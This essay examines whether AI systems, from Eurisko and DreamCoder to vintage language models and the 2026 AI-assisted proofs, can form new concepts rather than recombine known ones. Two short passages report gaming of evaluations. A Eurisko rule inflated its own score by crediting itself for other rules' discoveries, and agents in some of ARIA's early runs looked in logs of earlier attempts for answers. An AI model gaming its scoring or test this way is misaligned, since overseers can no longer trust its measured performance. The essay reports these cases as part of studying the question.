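Eurisko won a 1981 tournament in which players designed fleets of spaceships for a game called Traveller. The program started with 20 large ships, simulated battles between slightly different fleets, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. Some of its designs exploited loopholes. For example, a hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so a ship that needed 99 people and carried 101 could take one hit and still have enough crew. Lenat reviewed the program's rules about every 12 hours of computing,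 deleted bad ones and rewarded good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win.

Haase had another explanation for why AM stopped. He argued that a program can keep discovering things only if the concepts it produces can go back into the process that produced them. AM's method for making numbers could recognise only a few kinds of simple change to a list. The numbers it made were lists of Ts, which had no structure left for the method to work on, so AM used it only once. Haase's own program, Cyrano, represented a number as the class of all lists of one size, and it could in principle group these classes again. He hoped it would go on to discover remainders and fractions, but it hadn't yet done so.

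The evidence from AM is also hard to interpret. *Evaluating AM* (1978) raises the possibility that an author unconsciously writes rules that lead to ideas the author already knows. In *AM* (1984), Ritchie and Hanna complained that the program's techniques were obscure. HR, which Simon Colton and colleagues wrote in the 1990s, did produce a concept that its designers didn't know: numbers divisible by the number of divisors they have, such as 9, which has three. Two mathematicians had already defined these numbers in 1990.

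DreamCoder meets Haase's requirement more fully because it saves fragments of its solutions as functions and uses them to build later solutions. It also trains a network to predict which of these functions a new task will need.

Ellis and colleagues gave their program DreamCoder 60 physical laws and mathematical identities to learn from numerical examples. It started with arithmetic and basic operations on lists, but no concept of a vector. It built a function that multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Using the list (3, 4) as both inputs gives 9 + 16 = 25, and the square root of 25 is the length of the vector, 5. With functions like this one, DreamCoder built a template for inverse-square laws and used it for both gravity and electric charge. It eventually learned 93% of the laws and identities.

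This is real progress, because people had to supply the inverse-square quantity by hand in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. But people had already chosen mass, charge and distance as the quantities to relate. The 60 laws also included many simpler ones that needed the same parts, so the textbook had in effect provided the steps.

Later systems do this on a larger scale. Stitch, which Cao and Yang mention, extracts recurring fragments from large collections of programs. LILO (2023) combines Stitch with a language model that writes programs and gives each new function a readable name and description. The descriptions helped the model use the functions correctly.

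### Concepts from chess

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves, a search examined where they led, and training adjusted the network towards the moves that came out best in the search. The improved network then guided the next search. Nobody supplied human games or arranged these steps in a helpful order.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero by searching its network's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines it chose from those it rejected. They kept patterns that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a second network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new positions.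 All four did better on the new positions than they had at the start. Four players is a very small sample, and practice alone may explain part of the improvement.

AlphaZero is the best machine evidence that small steps can reach new concepts. A huge number of small adjustments apparently produced concepts that some of the world's strongest chess players lacked, and those players could then learn something from a handful of examples. However, AlphaZero could test any idea by playing it out and seeing who won.

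Asvin G. would call these implicit concepts, because they change which moves a player considers first but not which moves exist. An explicit concept adds a new kind of move, as colour did in the domino problem. In another of his examples, people in Königsberg wondered whether anyone could cross all seven of the city's bridges exactly once. Trying routes was as uninformative as trying arrangements of dominoes. Leonhard Euler counted the bridges at each of the city's four pieces of land. A walker who enters a piece of land in the middle of a walk also has to leave it, so only the start and finish can have an odd number of bridges. All four had an odd number, so no such walk exists.

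In Asvin G.'s account, a mathematician works on special cases and related questions, and becomes more or less confident in a conjecture depending on the results. If many attempts barely change that confidence, this suggests that the vocabulary lacks something. The account explains when to look for a new concept, such as counting the bridges, better than how to find one.

He suggests three ways that machines might create explicit concepts:

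- They could notice that the same structure keeps appearing in different proofs and turn it into a definition. DreamCoder does this with programs.
- Researchers could extract the implicit concepts inside a trained network and write them out as definitions. The chess study went part of the way.
- Machines could design new systems of axioms and judge them by how much mathematics they open up. This is the most ambitious option, and nobody has a good measure of how much mathematics a system opens up.

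Asvin G. also argues that a language model's concepts stay fixed while it works on a single problem. The network's weights do stay fixed, but a model can write down a definition, such as the one-sentence definition of Euler's count, and use it in the rest of its reasoning.

A more serious doubt is whether the steps are all of the same kind. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) distinguishes concepts that come from reflecting on existing mathematics, drawing analogies, trying to solve a problem, and connecting distant fields. It argues that the abilities involved probably can't substitute for one another, so skill at recombination isn't evidence that a system can invent a primitive concept. If that's right, a single step that needs an ability the learner lacks could stop it, even if it finds all the others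 easy.

### Can guarantees be chained?

Small steps can reach new concepts in one kind of task. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies problems that resemble a shell game. A ball is under one of five cups, each instruction rearranges all the cups, and the model has to write down where the ball is after every instruction.

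The model is a simplified one-layer transformer. It first learns from correct examples to carry out a single instruction, and the part that does this then stays fixed. A separate attention part learns to find the next instruction in the list. After training on problems of two instructions, the model can solve problems of four. It then labels problems of length 4 with its own answers, trains on them, and can solve problems of length 8. Eight rounds of this self-training take it from length 4 to length 1,024.

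The model needs to move to longer lists gradually because a wrong instruction often gives the right answer. Of the 120 ways to rearrange five cups, 24 take the ball from the first cup to the third. About a fifth of the instructions in a random list would give the correct next position by chance, so training doesn't force the model to focus sharply on the right one. Its focus is good enough for a list twice as long, but not for a much longer one. If the instructions only rotate the cups, just one of the five possible rotations takes the ball from the first cup to the third, and the model generalises to much longer lists without self-training.

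The theorem makes strong assumptions, including a vocabulary that grows without limit and a restricted form of attention. Still, it shows that a system can extend its own range without new human labels. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments.

The chain holds because each stage produces the labels for the next. Correct answers at length eight, for example, are the labels the model needs to train at length eight. The rule for carrying out an instruction never changes, so no stage requires a new concept. When a step does involve a new concept, correct answers from before the step may provide no labels for what comes after it. A learner that correctly answered every question about mixtures of water would still have no correct label for a mixture of water and mercury.

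Errors also build up. The theorem measures accuracy as an average over the steps, and it judges each step as if all the earlier ones were correct. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that 100 steps are all right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So 99% accuracy per step means that nearly two-thirds of the chains contain a mistake. In the shell game, a mistake doesn't disappear on its own, because an instruction never moves two different cups to the same place. Only another mistake can bring the ball back to the right cup. The table gives the chance that every step is right:

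| Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In the theorem, the error per step shrinks towards zero as the vocabulary grows. A real system has no such guarantee, but checking each step can help a lot. If a checker catches 95% of the wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and lets the learner try again, an error rate of 1% per step falls to about 0.05%. The chance of getting 100 steps right then rises from 37% to 95%.

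### Who checks each concept?

Maxwell could compare his models with experiments, AlphaZero had the rules of chess, and DreamCoder had the answers to its tasks. Such checks limit where the steps can lead. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, points out that a program experimenting in a Newtonian simulation could never discover more than Newtonian mechanics, because relativity is false in that world.

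A system that judges its own concepts can also give high scores to useless ones. Eurisko scored its rules by how valuable they had been, and one new rule quickly reached almost the maximum. Lenat eventually found that it did nothing except add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. He had to put part of the program where the rules couldn't change it.

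A check that works correctly may still test the wrong thing. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition, but not that the definition is worth having or means what its author intended. Cao and Yang's verifier gap is the extreme case, where a concept's value becomes clear only through later questions that nobody can state yet.

A learner facing an unsolved question could still judge a new concept by how well it works on questions with known answers. This is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the concept will give the right answer to the unsolved question. Newton's single universal time passed every such test for more than two hundred years, yet it gives the wrong answer to the 1900 question about simultaneity.

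## Can a model reach an idea kept out of its training data?

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He made the proposal at an AI summit in New Delhi, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Hassabis thinks this would test whether an AI system is truly general.

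The choice of cutoff year matters because by 1911 relative simultaneity, the equivalence principle and the mathematics of curved spaces were all in print. A model would still have to connect gravity with curvature and find the equations, which would be hard. But it wouldn't need to invent the equivalence principle, the step that Zahavy thinks language models can't make. A cutoff at the end of 1904 would exclude both that principle and special relativity.

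In May 2026 five researchers published fuller rules for what they call the Einstein Test. An expert committee chooses a past breakthrough and assembles everything people knew before it. The AI system trains on this material and receives a description of the problem scientists faced at the time. A team supplies any experimental results the system requests, if scientists of the period had or could have obtained them. The test ends when the system claims success, rightly or wrongly, or gives up. To pass, it must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

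It is hard to describe the problem without giving away the answer. One suggested task for special relativity is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, but nobody measured this effect until 1938. Telling a system that moving clocks really run slow gives it much of the new concept of time and leaves only the details to work out. The rules do warn against such hints.

### Training on old text

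*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) argues that telling a current model to forget everything after 1911 doesn't work reliably, and that later knowledge is especially hard to exclude when its link to the question is only causal. It therefore favours vintage language models, which researchers train from scratch on text from before a chosen date.

Several such models now exist. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one called TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared it with others. The table gives some of their results. The science questions are multiple-choice and written for schoolchildren, and guessing gets about 25% right. The last column is the share of historical events from before the cutoff that a version trained to answer questions could describe correctly, ignoring mistakes about the year.

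| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier science | Harder science | Events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30% | 22% | 0.5% |
| Machina Mirabilis | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% | 14% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% | 20% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% | 53% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 28% | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% | not tested |

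Even talkie, the strongest vintage model here, is only somewhat better at school science than GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Unfamiliar language explains part of the weakness. When Luo and colleagues rewrote common-sense questions in the style of the 1800s, Machina Mirabilis's score rose from 32% to 36% and GPT-2 XL's fell from 48% to 41%.

A bigger problem is getting accurate text from before 1931, since all of it has to come from scans of printed pages and ordinary scanning software makes many mistakes. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, found that a model trained on this software's raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI software reads the pages more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

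Nobody has yet run Hassabis's test on a vintage model nearly as capable as the best current models. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in the summer of 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest vintage models. *Lüshi-1840* (October 2026) describes a Classical Chinese model for research on historical language and on knowledge cutoffs.

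### Light in separate pulses

The most direct attempt so far is Machina Mirabilis, a model that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of observations and thought experiments that had led physicists to quantum mechanics and relativity, and used a modern model to judge its answers.

One of the observations was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light were only a wave, a bright enough red lamp should eventually deliver enough energy to free an electron from any metal. In fact, red light frees none from sodium, however bright it is, while faint violet light does. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets whose size depends on its frequency:

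K = hf − W

Here K is the most energy an electron can have as it leaves the metal, f is the frequency of the light, h is a constant, and W is the energy needed to escape. For sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1 electronvolts, so it can free an electron, which leaves with up to 0.8 electronvolts. A packet of red light carries about 1.8 electronvolts, which is too little to free one.

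One answer from Machina Mirabilis described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of a packet. But 张 reports that the model usually failed, and mostly imitated the language of physics in old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related. Hla himself drew only cautious conclusions.

The answer about pulses is weak evidence of a new concept. Taken alone, it doesn't connect the energy of a pulse with the light's frequency, and that connection explains the difference between red and violet. Isaac Newton had argued that light consists of small bodies, so books from before 1900 contained an older version of the idea. The model may have combined that version with the description in the prompt.

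Hla's prompts also made the task easier by listing the assumptions of classical physics. A physicist in 1900 had to notice an assumption before questioning it, whereas the model only had to choose one from the list. For general relativity, Hla supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift, which is very close to a statement of the equivalence principle. The experiment therefore tested whether a model could choose and develop an idea it was given, more than whether it could form one itself.

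A judge with modern knowledge may also read the right theory into a vague phrase. If it wrongly accepts 1% of meaningless answers, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 such answers passes.

### What talkie could do

Levine and colleagues trained talkie on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They mention Hassabis's question about general relativity, but their main experiment was more modest. It tested whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to write Python programs.

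Researchers gave a standard programming test to vintage and modern models of several sizes, matched in design. Each prompt included a few example programs, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models did far worse but improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example.

In the best of the published answers, Talkie wrote the decoding function for a simple cipher. The prompt contained the encoding function, which moves each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "f". Talkie copied that function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. That is plausible, but the answer is a small recombination of things the model already had or could see. People had used ciphers and subtraction for centuries before 1930, and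 the prompt supplied the Python.

The novelist Robin Sloan tried something closer to a scientific discovery. In the late 1930s, Claude Shannon showed in his master's thesis that electric circuits can carry out the logic of George Boole, a nineteenth-century mathematician. Current flows through two switches in a row on one wire only when the first *and* the second are closed, and through two switches on parallel wires when the first *or* the second is closed. Engineers could then use Boole's algebra to simplify a circuit before building it.

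Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, asked talkie whether electric circuits might correspond in any way to Boole's logic. The answer began "I think not" and denied that electricity could illustrate logic at all. Sloan doesn't consider this a fair test, since talkie has no training in long reasoning, where a model tries an idea, finds a problem and tries again. He would be more worried if a larger model still failed after a lot of coaching.

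Shannon's discovery is a good test for a vintage model because both of the ideas he connected were already in print and the connection is easy to check, but it mainly tests recombination. Sloan's question also named the two things to connect, so the model only had to judge whether the connection was real. If talkie had answered yes, we would also have needed to ask about unrelated pairs, such as electric circuits and Roman law, to find out whether it answers yes to every pair.

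### Leaks and gaps

A vintage model's training data may include text from after its cutoff. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he signed. It can also give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM, whose cutoff is 1913, produced answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both of TypewriterLM's leaks to long-running publications that the library had catalogued under the year they began.

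They also measured leaks by asking each model about events from after its cutoff. At most 0.9% of the answers showed real knowledge, but this test can miss leaks if a model recalls little of its training data. Machina Mirabilis could describe only 14% of the events from before 1900, so its 0.2% for later events may understate how much modern text it was trained on.

Questions about events, such as wars or presidencies, can also miss leaked concepts. For example, an edition of an old physics paper may include an introduction or footnotes by a later editor that could explain the paper in terms its author never had.

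Modern ideas can also enter after the main training. Levine and colleagues used one of Anthropic's Claude models to score talkie's answers during training, and another to write conversations with it. According to Luo and colleagues, Hla trained Machina Mirabilis to follow instructions using answers that modern models had written freely. Luo and colleagues were much more careful with TypewriterLM, whose practice answers could use only words from a particular old source text, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

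Vintage models' training data also leaves out much of what scientists of the time could read. Talkie and TypewriterLM were trained mostly on English text, but Einstein published his papers on relativity in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita's guide to calculating with curved spaces was in French. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, although its books include some science. A model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore fail Hassabis's test because it was never trained on the work that Einstein built on.

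### What a pass or a failure would mean

We can use Bayes' rule to see how much such an experiment should change anyone's mind about the claim that large language models can form concepts like Einstein's. After a test, we multiply the odds in favour of the claim by the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

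| Test | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, no leaks or hints | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.71 |
| Large model, leaks and hints | 50% | 25% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Small model, no leaks or hints | 2% | 1% | 2 | 0.99 |
| Small model, leaks and hints | 26% | 25% | 1.04 | 0.99 |

Leaks and hints make a pass much weaker evidence, because a model could pass without forming the concept. A small model's failure is almost no evidence that larger models would fail too, since a small model would probably fail either way. Machina Mirabilis is small and had strong hints, so its failures and its occasional good answers are both weak evidence. With a large model, hints could make a failure slightly more informative, because the model would have failed even with help.

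### Making current models change their approach

Researchers have also tested ordinary modern models on problems designed to require something new. This avoids the weakness of vintage models but makes it much harder to know what the model's training data contained.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, based a set of mathematics problems on Boden's types of creativity. A program generates the problems from 40 templates, so the researchers could control exactly which ones a model practised on. Their main experiments used reinforcement learning to train small models with about 7 billion parameters on 1,000 problems at a time. There were three kinds of test:

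- **Exploratory.** The model practises on simple problems and then faces more complex ones of the same type, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practising on an eight-sided one.
- **Compositional.** It practises two skills separately and then needs both at once.
- **Transformative.** It practises one method and then faces similar-looking problems on which that method is hopeless or extremely slow.

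An example of the last kind involves counting words, where a word is any string of letters. In training, the model might have three c's, two a's and two t's and have to count the possible five-letter words. Adding up the cases with one, two and three c's gives 30 + 60 + 40 = 130. In the test, it has n − 1 copies each of three letters and has to count the words of length n. Counting case by case becomes impractical as n grows. But an unlimited supply of letters would give 3ⁿ words, and the real supply rules out only the three that repeat a single letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

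Training helped most on exploratory problems. On one type of logic puzzle, accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 points at the difficulty levels practised in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the practised levels and 8 points on harder problems. Accuracy on compositional problems rose much less, typically by about six points, and it didn't rise at all on problems that combined common divisors with the roots of polynomials.

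On transformative problems, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but only because the old method still worked on some of the easier problems. In another, on matrix rank, accuracy fell from 70% to 40%, apparently because training had reinforced an approach that the model needed to abandon.

These results fit the idea that changing one's approach is harder than extending it. But the approach was new only relative to the practice problems. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a textbook method that was almost certainly in the models' pretraining data, so the test was whether they would use it. Problems could also be difficult without requiring a change of method. Sun and colleagues tested four of the leading models of early 2025 on increasingly complex problems that all used the same method, and accuracy fell to near zero at the highest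 levels. Current models are far better at mathematics, so none of these scores reflects their abilities.

### Solving research problems without the paper

*AInstein*, an early description of the project by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, proposed rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. But a model can still recognise a famous discovery from its structure.

The full study by Mishra and colleagues instead used 1,214 papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. A language model reduced each abstract to a statement of the problem without the solution. Another model then proposed a solution and revised it in response to criticism. The models' training data ended before the conference's submission deadline, though some of the papers may have been online earlier.

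With the best combination of models, a judge model rated 74% of the solutions as successful, but only 19% matched the published one. Mishra and colleagues conclude that models are solving the problems and not just remembering the answers. In a separate blind comparison on newer papers, 20 researchers judged whether the model's proposal or the published solution solved the problem better. When they had a preference, they chose the model's proposal 73.5% of the time. They also found the models' proposals more original. However, the researchers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Nobody tested the proposals, so they only had to sound good, which gave them an advantage over published methods that someone had to get working.

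The models failed to find one paper's method for speeding up AI agents that carry out tasks one step at a time. The method borrowed an idea from computer processors, which guess what they will need to do next, start early and throw away the work if the guess was wrong. The models instead suggested storing earlier results and using faster software. They very likely had the processor idea in their training data but didn't connect it to this problem. Two models did independently find the main idea of another paper, which was to extend a known type of memory network to curved space.

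AInstein therefore tests recombination, including combinations of distant ideas. It provides little evidence about whether a model can form concepts, since each paper already contained a useful statement of the problem.

### Worlds with different laws

Another way to keep an answer out of the training data is to make up the facts. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) did this in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). It built five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, each with about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. A system called Albert, which can run on different language models, had three to six instruments in each world and up to 24 hours to propose hypotheses, run experiments and revise its ideas.

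In the chemistry world, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. In the other three worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules. Scores had risen a lot over the previous six months.

The scoring was generous, because ARIA counted only the best of three runs in each world and didn't penalise wrong rules. If a model had a 30% chance of finding every rule in a single run, for example, it would have a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three. In some early runs, the agents could also see logs from previous attempts and sometimes looked there for the answers. ARIA then blocked access to the logs.

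This is strong evidence that models can discover rules that nobody has written down, at least in a simulation. Whether they formed new concepts is less clear. The instruments determine which quantities the system can measure, and choosing the right quantities can be the hard part. The Florentines had thermometers but didn't distinguish heat from temperature. A simulated world could test this if its laws made sense only in terms of a property that no instrument measures directly, like heat capacity in Black's work. Some of ARIA's worlds may already work this way, but the agency keeps the rules secret to keep them out of training data. ARIA considers it an open question whether models can invent new categories, and has asked for experiments that could settle it.

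### Rare facts

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, November 2026) links a model's likelihood of discovering something to facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

The idea comes from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 40 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 40/1,000, or 4%. If she had seen every species many times, she would expect few new ones. Similarly, a high share of facts that appear only once in the training data suggests that many other true facts are missing from it. A model whose probabilities reflect this should produce more statements that aren't in its data.

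Some of those statements will be false. Kalai and Vempala (2024), whose theory of such errors the study extends, assumed that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no room for discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume a frontier of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Ignoring some error terms, the expected probability D that the model gives to true discoveries satisfies

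α(1 − ρ)m ≤ D ≤ βm

Here m is the share of facts that appear once, and ρ is the fraction of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier. If m is 40%, α is 10%, β is 50% and ρ is 50%, D is between 2% and 20%. The model also makes errors at a fixed rate per discovery. If 10% of its candidates on the frontier are true, it will produce nine false ones for every discovery.

To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models to predict chemical formulas. Given a set of elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure with the composition removed, the model had to name the exact material. The training data came from a database as it stood in November 2024, and the test materials first appeared in it by September 2025. The share of training examples whose set of elements appeared only once ranged from 0% to 100%. A second task was to find a single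 change to a stretch of DNA that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types.

In both tasks, models trained on more one-off examples made more discoveries. More varied data alone doesn't explain this, because in one experiment every training set had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 sets of elements, and discoveries still increased with the share that appeared once. The effect disappeared when models trained on the same data three or five times. Training on DNA alone gave no such benefit for materials, although adding varied DNA examples to the materials data usually helped a little.

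These results are useful for choosing training data, but they concern recombining known parts. The theorem starts with a fixed set of possible statements. In the experiments, every correct answer was either a formula made from known elements or a DNA edit written in the usual four letters.

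## Did the mathematics that AI produced in 2026 need new concepts?

In the August 2026 essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and a co-author sorted AI's mathematical results into two groups. Some were counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove, and the others applied known techniques where experts hadn't thought to use them. They had not yet seen an AI develop a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, but they guessed that one would before long.

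AI has since helped to settle much harder questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, which many people thought would need a deep new idea. We can test whether the essay's claim still holds by asking what was new in each result. The new part might be a construction (a particular object nobody had built before) or a method for solving problems, but people can often assemble either from known parts. A new definition that other mathematicians adopt, or a new theory, would be better evidence of a new concept.

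### Erdős problem 1196

This problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as the primes or the numbers from 51 to 100. Erdős gave each one a score, the sum of 1/(a log a) over all its members a. The primes score about 1.64, and Jared Duker Lichtman proved in his doctoral thesis in 2022 that no primitive set scores higher, as Erdős had guessed.

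Erdős also guessed that the maximum score falls to exactly 1 as the numbers in the set get larger. Lichtman tried to prove this too but got stuck, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Liam Price, an amateur who didn't know the history, gave the problem to ChatGPT and got what looked like a solution.

The output, from the model GPT-5.4 Pro, suggested using a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. The chain starts at a number n and divides it by one of the prime powers that go into it exactly. It picks a power of the prime p with probability log p / log n. From 12, for example, it moves to 6 with probability 28%, to 4 with probability 44% and to 3 with probability 28%. It continues in the same way until it reaches 1. The proof then goes roughly like this:

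1. Every number the chain visits divides all the earlier ones, so the chain can visit at most one member of a primitive set.
2. The probabilities of visiting each member therefore add up to at most 1.
3. If the chain starts at a suitable random number, far larger than the ones in question, its probability of visiting a large number n is very close to 1/(n log n).
4. So the score of a primitive set of large numbers can't be much more than 1.

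The method was new, but its ingredients were old. Markov chains date from 1906, and the weights log p have been standard in the study of primes since the nineteenth century. Mathematicians then extended the method to other problems, which suggests that the chain is a useful concept in a modest sense, although a mathematician could have defined it in a sentence when Erdős posed the problem.

The solution was probably close to existing work. ChatAI's *A 23-Year-Old Amateur Used ChatGPT to Crack a 60-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, as saying that earlier researchers had "collectively made a slight wrong turn" at the start. Lichtman said ChatGPT's raw output was quite poor and that an expert had to sift through it. So people may deserve part of the credit for turning the output into a method that others could use.

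### Blowup in fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A famous problem is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof of blowup for a fluid pushed by an outside force. At about the same time Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to prove blowup, also with an outside force, for several related equations, including the Euler equations, which leave out friction.

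Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon the strategy that Alpöge and Buckmaster took from earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It builds a flow in stages, each of which adds a small, localised ripple of much higher frequency. The existing flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and then the next stage begins. The ripple has almost no effect on the slower flow that amplifies it, which keeps the calculation manageable. If each stage took half as long as the one before, for example, infinitely many stages would fit into a finite time, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

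Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already done this for similar equations, but the outside force they needed wasn't smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster made the force smooth, which was a difficult improvement to a human method. Tao called it a remarkable achievement, but nothing in his description suggests a new concept.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster removed the outside force from the Navier–Stokes problem. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the paths people expected. It starts with a computer calculation of a flow that is approximately discretely self-similar. In an exactly self-similar flow of this kind, if u(x, τ) is the velocity at position x when a time τ remains before blowup, then for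 some fixed number λ greater than 1,

u(x/λ, τ/λ²) = λ · u(x, τ)

If λ is 2, the same pattern reappears at half the size and twice the speed whenever the remaining time falls to a quarter of what it was, so the speed grows without limit.

The second half of the proof shows that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. A much simpler example of this kind of reasoning is that 1.4² is 1.96 and 1.5² is 2.25, so we know that some number between 1.4 and 1.5 has a square of exactly 2, even without writing it down. The new part of the Navier–Stokes proof is therefore mainly a construction, and people had already worked out what kind of construction would be enough.

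It is harder to say how much OpenAI's own proof relied on earlier work. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, mention a heated dispute about how much human mathematicians and AI each contributed.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. Apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every s at which the function is zero should have real part ½. These zeros control how far the primes stray from their expected pattern. A zero with real part β adds a fluctuation that grows like y^β to the count of primes up to y. If β were 0.6, then for y equal to a trillion, y^β would be about 16 times as large as the hypothesis allows, ignoring constants.

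Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in March 2026 Tao thought a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a link between previously unconnected areas. In August, Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have real part ½. But the number theorist James Maynard said in Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* that there was "no pathway" from any approach of this kind to proving the hypothesis itself.

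In October, OpenAI announced 377 results on one day, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and says that the real parts of all the zeta function's zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. Human experts have worked through the proof, so it is unusually good evidence about whether new concepts were needed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof introduced no new concepts, contrary to what mathematicians had long expected, and was instead built on hidden connections between old ones. It relied partly on techniques pioneered by Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, and Dunn called it a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas.

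This means that experts can be wrong when they judge that a question needs a new concept.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. He released it only as computer code, about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the right statement and that the proof is valid. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

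Bartosz Naskręcki's online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The estimate is about sums that compare the primes up to y with their expected pattern. It puts an upper limit on suitable combinations of these sums, roughly

y^(½ + 9ε)

for every y between Y and Y^(3/2), where Y can be as large as we like and ε as small as we like. Suppose there were a zero with real part 0.6. If we choose ε = 0.01, the limit is y^0.59, and a fluctuation that grows like y^0.6 would eventually break it. The same reasoning excludes every zero to the right of ½. A known symmetry pairs any zero with real part β with another at 1 − β, so there can't be any to the left either.

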